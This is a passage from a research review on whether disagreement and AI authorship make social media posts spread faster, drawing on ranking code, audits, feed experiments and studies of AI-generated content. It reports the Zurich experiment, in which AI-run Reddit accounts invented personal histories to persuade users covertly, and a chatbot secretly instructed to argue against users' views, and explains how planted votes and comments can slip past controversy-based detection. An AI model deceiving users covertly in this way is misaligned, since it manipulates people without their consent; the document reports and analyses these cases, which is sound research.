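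Further changes followed within months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was developing models to predict how long people would spend on a post and whether they would finish it. Peter Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, described a larger update in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X had begun checking whether posts were labelled as fishing for replies. The code excludes predicted replies to such posts from their ranking, but Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active.

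The same release contained an unused rule that would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%, including those with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls this pattern "negativity". If X switched the rule on, posts that people reposted without liking would reach far fewer strangers, whatever the reason for the reposts.

The published weights also only partly explain how X ranks posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that data matter much more than code, because the model learns from records of what users did. If users became more argumentative, X's ranking would change without anyone editing a weight. Outsiders also can't verify that X runs the code it publishes.

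### Falsehoods and disputes

Li and Gao studied misinformation rather than disagreement, but their data help separate the two. They used 40.3 million posts about the 2024 American election and labelled a post low-credibility or high-credibility if it linked to a site on a list of low-credibility or high-credibility news sites. Only 2.2% of the posts received a label.

They then compared 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts that had attracted the same total engagement:

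| Average per post | Low-credibility | High-credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Replies as a share of replies, reposts and quotes | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The low-credibility posts got more of their engagement from shares and less from replies. Disputes would presumably do the opposite. Research showing that false stories spread widely therefore doesn't show that arguments do, because the two may spread through different reactions.

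To find out how ranking affects this difference, Li and Gao built a simulation:

1. They trained a model on the election posts to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes.
2. They combined the predictions using X's 2023 formula, adding a weight of their own for quotes. Posts with higher scores received more simulated views.
3. They adjusted the simulation until its reply counts resembled the real ones.
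4. They ran it 100 times on 2,500 posts of each kind, then changed only the scoring rule and ran it again.

Halving the reply weight slightly increased the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to credible posts. Of 2,083 weight combinations, 74.3% made the gap less favourable to credible posts. The weights from August 2026 made no statistically significant difference.

Li and Gao got better results with a different kind of rule, which scaled down the score of any post with few predicted replies and quotes so that likes and reposts couldn't fully make up for the shortage. This reduced the low-credibility posts' share of views by up to 8.2%, depending on the threshold. The same rule would probably help contentious posts, since people who disagree tend to say so in replies and quotes. A platform that adopted it to limit unreliable news might therefore show users more arguments.

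The paper's title overstates these results. Low-credibility posts had no overall advantage over credible ones, averaging only a third as many real views in a sample of 18,884 labelled posts. Their "advantage" is that they got more views than they would have under the stricter rule. X's formula also can't account for most of the false rumours that Vosoughi and colleagues studied, because those spread from 2006 to 2017 and Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order until 2016.

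The difference in replies also seems to depend on the source rather than on whether a claim is false. Li and Gao examined 851 posts on X with fact-checking notes written by users, who rated nearly all of the posts misleading. Likes and reposts made up a smaller share of engagement with these posts than with similar posts without notes. This could be because people argue with claims they recognise as dubious, or because arguments attract the volunteers who write notes. A false post that people dispute would then have the same pattern of engagement as other disputed posts.

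### What X's feed selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of what Twitter's algorithm actually showed people, rather than what its code could do. In February 2023, a browser extension collected posts from the feeds of 806 users. The researchers compared the posts the algorithm chose for each user with the most recent posts from accounts that user followed, and asked the user about both.

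In the algorithmic feed, 46% of political posts expressed hostility to a political out-group and 62% expressed anger, compared with 38% and 52% in the chronological feed. If the two feeds drew on similar pools of posts, the algorithm was about 1.4 times as likely to select a hostile political post as one that wasn't hostile. Yet the users were less satisfied with the political posts the algorithm chose than with those in the chronological feed.

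The audit is good evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured divisive posts at the time, but it doesn't show whether readers disagreed about them. The ranking probably gave replies a weight close to 13.5 during the audit, so the size of the effect may be different now.

A newer audit measured something closer to disagreement, which is whether posts conflict with users' values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 X users about their values, using a psychological scale of 19 values such as humility and hedonism. They rated the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same scale. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed than posts that matched them.

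Epstein and colleagues attribute this to users, who were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. That fits Mochon and Schwartz's finding that people respond more to opposing political content. It also suggests how disagreement could increase reach on X: people argue with posts they dislike, the model learns to predict this, and X shows them more such posts.

But a conflict of values between one reader and one post doesn't make the post controversial. An advertisement for a luxury watch might conflict with the humility of everyone who sees it without causing any argument. The effect also wasn't the same for everyone. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Democrats saw more provocative posts than others, for reasons that remain unclear.

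### Experiments that changed the feed

Audits can't show what happens to people when the ranking changes. Piccardi and colleagues tested this without X's cooperation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Their browser extension worked on the "For You" feed as follows:

1. It intercepted each batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements, before the user saw it.
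2. It extracted the text, including the text of any quoted post, and a classifier picked out the political posts.
3. A language model scored the political posts for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes.
4. The extension rearranged the batch according to the user's experimental group and returned it to the browser.

The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. One part reduced exposure to hostile posts and another increased it. Seeing less hostility made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

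The two-point change is small, but it came after only ten days. The experiment's design matters more for premise C than the change in attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues changed how many people saw a hostile post without changing the post, its author or its readers. They didn't measure how far the posts then spread to others, and with so few participants the experiment would have had a negligible effect on that spread.

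In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 active American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

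The explanation is that users changed whom they followed. The algorithm showed more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional news media. Users who saw this content began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. So a change in ranking can alter the network through which later posts spread, and switching the algorithm off doesn't restore the old network.

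Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between parties, while Piccardi and colleagues did find one. A likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues specifically altered exposure to hostile posts, whereas Gauthier and colleagues switched feeds, which changes many things at once.

### Findings about people and findings about platforms

Findings about what people do after seeing a post are the most likely to carry over from one platform to another. Donati and Song's result is one of these, because they kept the audience equal across versions. The finding that X users engaged more readily with posts they disagreed with may be another, although X had chosen which of those posts they saw.

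The larger cascades of false rumours also seem to reflect people's behaviour rather than ranking, since most of them grew when Twitter did little ranking. But that finding is about falsehood, and Li and Gao's figures are a reason not to extend it to disputes.

Findings about total comments, views or reposts apply to a particular platform at a particular time. Hessel and Lee found their link between approval and comments on Reddit when it ranked posts lower if readers were divided. Milli and colleagues' result comes from Twitter when it gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. By August 2026 that ratio was 10, or 40 between mutual followers. Jasser and colleagues' result on thread size is likewise specific to Reddit at the time they studied it.

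Premise C is therefore not true in general. Disagreement can prompt more reactions on several platforms, but the downvotes would reduce a post's audience under Reddit's archived formula, while the replies could increase it on X. The premise might still be true for one platform in one period.

An investigator therefore has to judge whether a post spread "unusually fast" by comparing it with other posts from the same platform and the same few weeks. According to Mick, X changed the weight for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. A threshold based on summer posts could start flagging ordinary arguments by winter, or stop flagging campaigns, even if neither people nor campaigns behaved differently.

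## Whether posts written by language models spread in the same way

Premise D is that posts written by language models spread in the same way as posts written by people. It raises the questions of whether AI-written posts get as much engagement as human ones, whether divisive AI-written posts get more than neutral ones, and whether AI-written posts spread faster. Several large studies deal with engagement, but very little research compares divisive AI-written posts with neutral ones. The main studies count reactions, reposts or comments without measuring how quickly they arrive.

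The neglected comparison between a model's divisive posts and its neutral ones matters most for detection. If AI-written posts got 20% more comments than human ones whatever their subject, a model's divisive posts would have no advantage over its neutral posts, and disagreement would not explain the extra comments.

### A million posts on LinkedIn

The best evidence on AI-written text comes from LinkedIn. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) examined 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 authors from June 2025 to February 2026. A detector gave each post an AI score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that a model had probably written or heavily edited. The average score was about 0.5.

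People who use AI a lot may differ from other authors in many ways, so Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author, using 559,149 posts by the 106,968 authors who had at least two. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts got 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments combined). That is about one extra reaction for the median post, which had 66 reactions and 5 comments. Over the whole scale, from 0 to 1, the difference would compound to about 16%.

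Wu and colleagues then estimated how much of this association ten features of the posts could account for:

| Features | Share of the association with engagement |
|---|---|
| Length (AI-assisted posts were longer) | 59.9% |
| Links (AI-assisted posts had fewer) | 34.0% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | 4.8% |
| Hashtags, emoji and bulleted lines | −3.2% |
| Positive or negative tone | −3.1% |
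| All ten features | 92.4% |

A negative share means that the feature reduced engagement with AI-assisted posts. For example, these posts were slightly less positive than the author's other posts, and positive posts got more engagement.

Once the analysis included all ten features, the AI score no longer had a significant association with total engagement, although a small association with comments remained. A post twice as long as the author's others got 24% more engagement, and a post with a link got 17% less. Someone who wrote a longer post by hand and left out the link might therefore get most of the same benefit.

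Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting history than in the first. Those whose score fell by at least 0.1 got 6.4% less. This doesn't show that AI caused the change, since someone trying to build an audience might start using AI and put more effort into each post at the same time.

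The advantage on LinkedIn is not evidence about divisive content. The 20% of authors with the highest AI scores devoted 1.6% of their posts to politics, compared with 5.9% for the 20% with the lowest. The high-scoring group wrote more about employment, science and technology. Length and a lack of links accounted for most of the advantage, and neither has an obvious connection with disagreement.

Extra comments on LinkedIn also don't necessarily mean an argument. In one popular post, the writer promised to send something to anyone who commented with a particular word. A post like that could collect hundreds of comments without anyone disagreeing. The data had no share counts and did not separate kinds of reaction, so they can't show whether posts travelled further or divided their readers.

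### AI-generated pictures and videos

Most of the evidence from X concerns pictures and videos. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a user-written fact-checking note from X's Community Notes programme. They used a language model to identify 6,024 posts whose notes referred to AI-generated content.

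The table shows how much more engagement these posts got than the other misleading posts, first as a simple average and then after controlling for topic, tone, type of media and the author's account.

| Measure | Simple difference | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +40.2% | +12.3% |
| Reposts | +16.9% | +15.9% |
| Likes | +47.8% | +19.3% |

The adjusted figures imply that the AI-generated posts got only about 3% more reposts per view (1.159 / 1.123). They had a larger audience, but the people who saw them were only slightly more likely to share them. This is a rough calculation, because reposts also increase views.

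Only 12.6% of the AI-generated posts, or about 760, had no picture, video or animation. Readers can often explain why a photograph looks fake, but they can find far less evidence in a paragraph written by a language model, so much of the AI-written text in the sample was probably placed in the comparison group.

Both groups consist of posts that somebody noticed and checked, which favours popular ones. An earlier study, *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024), used the same notes to find 556 posts with AI-generated pictures or videos. They had more than 1.5 billion views in total, an average of about 2.7 million each. Few posts by a campaign's accounts would get close to that many.

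The AI-generated posts in the study by Drolsbach and colleagues were also less political than the others (39% compared with 47%), less often negative (61% compared with 72%), and about twice as likely to be about entertainment. Because the study controlled for topic and tone, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole advantage. But the statistical model estimated a single effect of AI across all topics, so it can't show whether an AI-generated attack on immigrants would outperform an AI-generated picture of a film star.

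*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) suggests that AI-generated pictures spread more through approval than through argument. The study uses more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, up to January 2026. A post counted as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. AI-generated pictures were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as in the whole sample, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. Roughly 1.6% of the AI-generated pictures therefore went viral, compared with 1% of all posts in the sample.

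Real pictures and videos with misleading captions were slightly under-represented among viral posts, but they drew more replies and reposts relative to likes. Chrysidis and colleagues interpret this as a sign of public discussion or controversy. Their index adds replies and reposts together, so it can't distinguish arguing with a post from sharing it. Still, an investigator would have been wrong to expect AI-generated pictures to stand out by the arguments beneath them.

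*The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 239,526 Instagram images about the American presidential election, posted between April and August 2024. AI-generated images that were not memes got fewer likes and comments than other images, after controlling for the account's followers. Memes got more, and AI-generated memes got an additional boost. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the people who choose which images to post and fit them into a format that others recognise.

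The results may differ between the two platforms because the studies used different comparison groups. Drolsbach and colleagues compared AI-generated posts only with other misleading posts that had received a note, while Chang and colleagues compared AI-generated images with all kinds of election images, including photographs from major news outlets. Neither result shows how using AI affects the spread of a given message.

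Chang and colleagues classified captions by whether they supported or attacked each party. They found that Republican-leaning accounts used AI more for attacks, while Democratic-leaning accounts used it more to support their own side. But they did not compare engagement with AI-generated attacks to engagement with AI-generated support.

### AI-written text in an election

*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers both images and text in 24.7 million posts about the 2024 American election, from July to September of that year. Automated detectors classified about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated. The text figure is low enough that detector errors could account for a good part of it.

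About 3% of the people who shared AI-written text accounted for 80% of it, and 10% of those who shared AI-generated images accounted for 80% of the images. Chen, Ye and colleagues identified "superspreaders" using a score that combines volume and popularity. An account's score is the largest number h for which at least h of its AI-generated posts got at least h reposts each. An account with ten such posts that each got ten reposts scores 10, while an account with one post that got 10,000 reposts scores 1.

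The top 1% of accounts by this measure included 175 that shared text and 128 that shared images. They were more likely than other sharers of AI-generated content to show signs of automation.

The text superspreaders also used less toxic language than other accounts that shared AI-written text. This is the study's closest evidence on whether hostile AI-written posts spread further, and it suggests they spread less. However, the toxicity score covers everything an account posted, including text written by people. Divisive posts can also be polite, like the question about abortion limits that Seckin and colleagues found on Reddit.

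The published version of the study, *Synthetic politics* (2025), adds that the superspreaders' AI-generated images drew more positive and less toxic replies than their other images. That again looks more like approval than controversy. But superspreaders are by definition accounts whose posts people were willing to repost, so they may get friendlier replies than a typical campaign account would.

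### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

Only one of these studies examines a known influence campaign before and after it began using a language model. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles from DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. The site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to rewrite them. Some articles still contained notes from the model, including one that described a cynical tone towards the American government.

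DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as it had in a busier period before it. Wack and colleagues used that period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Wack and colleagues also conclude that DC Weekly covered a wider range of topics. Their main measure, the average mix of topics within each article, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is only indirect evidence, because an article about both crime and Ukraine raises the average even if the site has covered both subjects for years. Stronger evidence is that the site started drawing on mainstream and foreign-language sources that were new to it.

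The study measures what the campaign produced but doesn't measure how it spread. Some of DC Weekly's stories did spread widely. For example, tens of thousands of people on social media repeated its false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. But Wack and colleagues describe these stories as carefully crafted narratives, and the AI-rewritten news as a backdrop that made the site look genuine. The rewritten articles may therefore have helped a false story spread without spreading much themselves.

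Publishing more posts can also produce more large cascades, even when no individual post is more likely to spread. Goel and colleagues found that one in 4,000 Twitter cascades attracted 100 or more participants. Suppose each of a campaign's posts had that same chance, independently of the others. With 1,000 posts, the probability of at least one such cascade would be about 22% (1 − 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰). With 2,400 posts, an increase of the size seen at DC Weekly, it would be about 45%, but the cascade would look like those started by other accounts. An investigator might therefore learn more from how many posts the accounts published than from how any one post spread.

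### Fitting a post to its community

Because a language model can write a separate version of a message for each forum, a campaign can influence whether readers divide over it.

Suppose a campaign wants to stop a town from housing refugees. It could call refugees criminals in a post on the town's subreddit, which might get 50 upvotes and 50 downvotes. Or it could have a language model read the forum and write a complaint that the council ignored residents and that rents are already too high. If that post got 75 upvotes and 25 downvotes, it would be well outside the 40–60% band that Reddit uses to label comments controversial. With 50 net votes instead of none, it would also rank under Reddit's archived formula as if it were 21 hours newer than the first post.

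The more successful version would thus reach more people while looking less controversial, so the label would pick out the campaign's less successful posts. A campaign that wanted to start a quarrel could instead have a model write several versions, then post the one most likely to divide the forum.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment in tailoring on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers secretly used AI-run accounts to post these counterarguments. The original poster awards a "delta" to a reply that changes their view (*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, 2026). In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release.

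The Zurich team's system worked as follows:

1. Language models wrote sixteen possible replies to a post.
2. Another model compared the candidates in a tournament and picked a winner.
3. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay.

The team tried three versions of the system. The first wrote generic replies. The second personalised them, using a model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The third, called "community aligned", used a model trained further on past replies that had earned deltas, so that it would learn what persuades people on r/changemyview.

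According to public reports cited by Jaidka and Ahmed, the accounts earned 6 to 12 deltas each. They averaged about 46 comments each, which would mean roughly one delta for every four to eight comments. Language models can evidently write replies that members of this community accept. But the archive doesn't identify which version of the system wrote each comment, so outsiders can't use it to test whether community alignment helped.

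A delta also records the opinion of one person who had asked to hear counterarguments and who may be much more open to persuasion than the rest of the audience. It doesn't show whether other readers upvoted the reply. The accounts generally left a single comment in each thread and did not start the discussions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how AI-written posts spread.

The comments do show what tailoring can involve. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, 67% referred to the identity of the reader or another group, or claimed an identity for the account, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. About 73% expressed some agreement and 93% some disagreement, so well over half did both. Conceding a point first might make a hostile argument less likely to split its readers. But the AI comments were still more adversarial than human counterarguments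 from the same forum.

The experiment caused an outcry. Users had not consented, and the accounts had invented personal histories, including trauma and professional expertise. The researchers had also profiled people from their old posts and told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations. They informed the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the draft paper was taken offline.

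### When the readers are AI agents

On Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, language models write most of the posts and most of the responses. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) examined 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*. They counted a post as propaganda if it used persuasive techniques in a deliberate attempt to shape attitudes or behaviour. A language model did the classification, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of two experts.

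About 1% of the posts were political propaganda. Fifty agents, or 3.5% of those that posted any propaganda, wrote 49% of it. A minority of agents repeated much the same message in several posts.

Propaganda of all kinds received an average of 7.8 comments, and other posts received 7.0. This is one of the few comparisons between persuasive and ordinary posts that are both written by AI, but the difference is less than one comment. The averages appear to exclude the more than two thirds of posts that had no comments, because 879,606 comments across all posts would average only 1.3 per post. If so, they would not show whether agents ignored propaganda more often than other posts.

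It is also unclear whether the extra comments were arguments. Of the comments on political propaganda, 69% were neither political nor propaganda, and only 6.6% were political propaganda themselves. Jose and colleagues found limited evidence that comments amplified the message. They did not measure whether commenters disagreed with it or how quickly discussions grew.

Moltbook is also a poor guide to what people would do. An agent may comment because its owner told it to be active, and it has no party or neighbourhood to defend. Some accounts may belong to the same owner, and people may be posing as agents. The results are more useful as a warning about platforms that mix agents and people, where a post could draw many replies without interesting many humans.

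### How to test the premise

Premise D remains largely untested for divisive text. The studies on LinkedIn and X are good evidence that AI-assisted or AI-generated posts can do at least as well as others, but they don't show that disagreement has the same effect on an AI-written post as on a human-written one.

A direct test would need four kinds of post on the same subjects: divisive and neutral posts by people, and divisive and neutral posts by a model. Researchers would show them to similar audiences chosen at random, and then calculate:

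relative effect = (AI divisive ÷ AI neutral) ÷ (human divisive ÷ human neutral)

Each term is the average number of comments for that kind of post. Suppose divisive and neutral posts by people average 60 and 40 comments, and those by a model average 66 and 55. The AI-written posts of both kinds get more comments, but divisiveness raises their number by only 20%, compared with 50% for posts by people. The relative effect is 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8, so a detector based on human posts would overestimate the difference between divisive and neutral AI-written posts. Researchers could do the same calculation with the time to the first 100 comments or the number of people who see a post.

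Researchers would also have to check that readers disagreed about the posts, since a model might write a hostile post that the whole audience likes. They would need participants' consent, which rules out repeating the Zurich experiment, but they could build a platform for volunteers.

### Reaching people and changing their minds

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built such a platform, though for a chatbot rather than for social media posts. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who used the chatbot for ordinary tasks for four weeks before the experiment started. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

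- One group used a normal chatbot.
- Another used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
- The third used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

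Velez and colleagues distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier conversations received more than twice as many covert arguments as those in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in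 the open conversation.

A social media post is in some ways more like the passing remark than the long conversation, because most people read it only briefly. A campaign could therefore reach a large audience and change few minds. The comparison is loose, since a post can also start an argument among friends, and many posts on the same subject might together persuade more than one would. Velez and colleagues also point out that their chatbot was deliberately restrained and that small effects could matter in a close election.

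Spread and persuasion can also move in opposite directions. In Donati and Song's experiments, critical comments increased engagement with a cause but reduced donations to it. Evidence that language models write persuasive messages therefore doesn't support premise D. A campaign whose posts spread widely may still persuade no one, though it may not need to if its aim is to make two groups angrier with each other.

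## How controlled accounts and bought votes change the pattern

Comments, reshares and votes from controlled accounts count towards a post's measured speed, size and apparent level of disagreement, so a campaign can distort all three. This challenges Premise E, which is that controlled accounts leave the pattern of spread recognisable.

### Forty planted comments

Suppose a Reddit thread gets 100 comments in its first hour, 40 of them from controlled accounts. Genuine users wrote the other 60, so the measured comment rate is 67% higher than the genuine one.

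Subtracting the 40 planted comments would not show how the thread would have grown without the campaign, because some genuine comments may be replies to planted ones. If 20 genuine comments are such replies, and the people who wrote them would not otherwise have commented, the thread would have had 40 comments without the campaign rather than the 60 that subtraction gives.

| What the investigator counts | Comments in the first hour | Time to 100 comments at that pace |
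|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 60 minutes |
| Genuine comments only | 60 | 100 minutes |
| Genuine comments that did not depend on the campaign | 40 | 150 minutes |

A campaign can distort a thread's early speed more easily than its final size. If the thread eventually reaches 1,000 comments and the campaign adds no more, those 40 early comments make up only 4% of the total.

Counting commenters instead of comments helps only if the campaign reuses its accounts. Suppose 50 people wrote the 60 genuine comments. If five controlled accounts wrote the other 40, the thread has 55 commenters, 10% more than without the campaign. If 40 accounts wrote one comment each, it has 90 commenters, 80% more.

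Planted comments can also change how researchers classify the thread. Under Jasser and colleagues' one-reply rule, if each reply has a 2% chance of being labeled, adding 40 replies to a thread of 60 raises its chance of counting as controversial from 70% to 87%. The campaign could make the thread look both faster and more controversial just by adding replies. An investigator would then find the association expected under premise B, even if disagreement had not attracted anyone.

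Controlled accounts can also distort the shape of the comment tree. Hessel and Lee found that shape was more informative about controversy than the rate of commenting, but two controlled accounts can create a long branch of replies just by arguing with each other.

### A hundred added upvotes

Votes from controlled accounts can make a post look less divisive. If these accounts add 100 upvotes to a post with 50 upvotes and 50 downvotes, its upvote share rises from 50% to 75%.

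| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes and downvotes | 50 and 50 | 150 and 50 |
| Share of upvotes | 50% | 75% |
| Within the 40–60% band? | Yes | No |
| Score in Reddit's sort by controversy | 100 | 5.8 |
| Position under Reddit's archived "hot" formula | – | As if posted 25 hours later |

Reddit labels only comments as controversial, but researchers can apply the same 40–60% test to posts. After the added votes, this post no longer counts as controversial, although its genuine readers are as divided as before. It also ranks higher, so more people see it. An investigator relying on premise B would look for it among controversial posts, where it no longer appears.

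The effect is smaller when more people have voted. If a post had 500 genuine upvotes and 500 genuine downvotes, the same 100 added upvotes would raise the upvote share to only 54.5%, and the post would still count as controversial.

Added downvotes can make a comment look disputed. A comment with 70 upvotes and 30 downvotes would enter the band after 17 more downvotes, even though most genuine voters liked it.

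### Experiments with a single vote

These calculations treat genuine votes as fixed, but people may vote differently after seeing how others have voted. Several researchers have tested this by adding votes at random.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave some comments on a social news site an upvote and others a downvote. The upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The downvote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it. The size of the upvote's effect depended on the topic and on whether voters were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies.

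Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people followed a downvote and others voted against it, and the two reactions cancelled out. Muchnik and colleagues also checked whether the added vote had merely attracted a different kind of voter, and found little sign of this. The share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, which suggests that the added votes changed some people's opinions of the comments.

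The equivalent experiment on Reddit ran from September 2013 to January 2014. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, describe how it worked:

1. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on Reddit and assigned it at random to receive an upvote, a downvote or no vote.
2. The program cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour.
3. Four days later, it recorded the post's score.
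4. Glenski and Weninger subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups.

They did the same with new comments on posts that were rising up the page. The samples included 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

| Average change in final score | One random upvote | One random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the site studied by Muchnik and colleagues | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
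| Reddit comments | No significant change | −37% |

The averages misrepresent the typical post, since at least half of the Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the same posts, found that an added upvote did not change the median score. It mainly raised the chance of a rare high score. Posts with the added upvote were 24.6% more likely than untouched posts to reach a score of 2,000.

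Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility. An upvote moved a post up the page, where more people saw it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. For comments, they suggest that a single downvote in a large thread may have pushed a comment out of the 200 that Reddit showed by default. Ranking can't explain the result of the earlier experiment, because the site used in it ordered comments only by time.

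Single votes may also matter because so few people vote. Glenski and colleagues say that about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see, though this is a rough estimate that does not come from their own data.

Subtracting a campaign's votes from a post's total doesn't restore the score it would have had, because the planted votes may have caused some of the genuine votes that followed. Each experiment tested only one planted vote, so the results can't show how large this effect would be for 100. The experiments also measured scores rather than comments or controversy, and Reddit has changed its ranking since. On X, which ranks posts by predicted reactions, planted likes and replies would have a less direct effect.

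### Votes that Reddit removes

Reddit was removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day by July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). The company's AI tools had also reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. The number of fake votes removed is hard to interpret without knowing how many votes people cast and how many fake ones Reddit missed.

Removing fake votes makes the final totals more accurate, but it can mislead researchers who collect those totals later. Suppose the 100 added upvotes push the evenly split post to the top of its subreddit, where it draws 500 comments, and Reddit then deletes the fake votes. A researcher who downloads the data a month later finds a post with 50 upvotes, 50 downvotes and 500 comments. The fake upvotes produced the audience, but the post looks like evidence that controversy makes posts spread. Nobody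 has shown how often this happens, but the possibility is another reason to record votes as they arrive.

Many of the accounts behind such activity may have nothing to do with politics. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that companies are posting disguised advertisements on Reddit, hoping chatbots will repeat them. Google's parent company and OpenAI both have deals to use Reddit's content. An investigator who finds clear evidence of planted comments may therefore have found an advertiser rather than a political campaign.

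Checking that a human is behind each account would not be enough either, because campaigns can pay people to post, and a person can paste in text from a language model.

### Bots in political arguments on Twitter

Before language models were widely available, researchers studied automated accounts, or bots, on Twitter. Not every bot is part of a campaign, since news organisations also automate their accounts.

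Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable sources around the 2016 American election. They used a program called Botometer to estimate how automated each account was. In a random sample of accounts that had shared such articles, Botometer classified only 6% as bots, but these posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to the articles. It classified 33% of the most active sharers as bots.

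Some accounts posted the same article hundreds or thousands of times. The more tweets an article had, the larger the share that came from a few accounts. Counting tweets could therefore make an article seem far more widely shared than counting people would.

The finding most relevant to premise E is about timing. Shao and colleagues examined the 1,000 most widely shared articles and found that bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared, so any measure of early speed would include this bot activity. They suggest that the bots helped these articles go viral by exposing more people to them early on.

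That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the comparison left out articles that failed to spread. A bot that posts every article from a website will be among the first to share the ones that fail as well as the ones that spread. Shao and colleagues also found that human sharing rose more than proportionally with bot sharing. This could mean that bots attracted human sharers, or that bots shared articles that were already popular.

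People retweeted posts by bots about as often as posts by other people, but the most influential accounts in the network were unlikely to be bots.

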